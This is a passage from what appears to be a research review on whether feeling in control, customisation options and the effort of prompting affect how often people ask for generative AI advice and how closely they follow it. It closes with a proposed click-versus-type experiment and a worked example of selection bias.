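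People may also feel in control however much of the advice they use. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people who wrote with an AI described adapting its text to their own taste and voice, even when they kept a lot of it. A host who pastes in a whole menu and changes one dish may feel as much in control as a host who writes most of the plan alone. If so, ratings of felt control would be a poor measure of reliance.

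Two other experiments varied how much people could customise an AI or another decision aid, but measured different outcomes. In *Shorter and Simpler*, 194 people asked Google's Gemini about health topics, and options for customising its answers made them feel more in control. *Shorter and Simpler* measured satisfaction, the AI's credibility and the intention to check facts. Kilburn and Jackson (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, found that people did not trust decision aids significantly more when they could customise them. This doesn't contradict the forecasting experiments, because people may choose an algorithm they distrust when they can correct it.

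Of comfort, control and effort, only control has good experimental evidence of an effect. People are more willing to commit to an algorithm's output when they can change it, but they tend to follow it less closely when they have more freedom to change it. Both findings come mainly from numerical forecasts. No study has tested whether *feeling* in control affects requests for generative AI's advice when everyone has the same control.

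### The effort of asking

Asking for advice took every event planner only two clicks, so their ratings of difficulty and effort could reflect only how they perceived those clicks. The 16 people who never asked had no such experience to rate.

Asking an AI for help takes more work when people write their own prompts. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), some participants who had to summarise a satirical article did most of the work themselves, writing a summary and then asking the AI to expand it. One explained that the article was "too long to paste". AI help reduced the mental effort people reported on 15 of the tasks but significantly changed completion time on only three. An AI can therefore make a task feel easier without making it quicker, and a rating of "effort" may mix how hard a task feels with how long it takes.

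More control can also mean more effort. In a survey about the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers, *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), most people said they wanted some influence over these instructions. The most popular option, chosen by 20%, was to set preferences without writing the instructions from scratch. Some people found full control overwhelming or doubted they had the skill to use it. A host might value being able to change everything about an AI's dinner plan and still prefer a button that requires no decisions.

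None of these studies randomly varied how hard it was to ask while keeping the task and the advice the same, so an effect of effort on requests is plausible but untested. Its effect on reliance is also untested. The event-planning ratings were a poor guide to reliance because they covered the effort of getting a response, not of editing it. Pasting in a plan takes less work than checking it for missing invitations.

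An experiment could offer all hosts the same advice but give half of them a button to request it and require the other half to type a prompt. The effect on requests would be easy to measure, but differences in who chooses to ask would distort the effect on reliance. Suppose 100 keen hosts copy 80% of any advice they see and 100 lukewarm hosts copy 40%. If everyone clicks the button, the average is 60%. If typing puts off half of the lukewarm hosts but none of the keen ones, the average among those who still ask rises to about 67%, even though no host copies more than before. To find out whether effort itself changes reliance, researchers would have to assign hosts to click or type without letting them decline, then compare how much of the advice each group copies.
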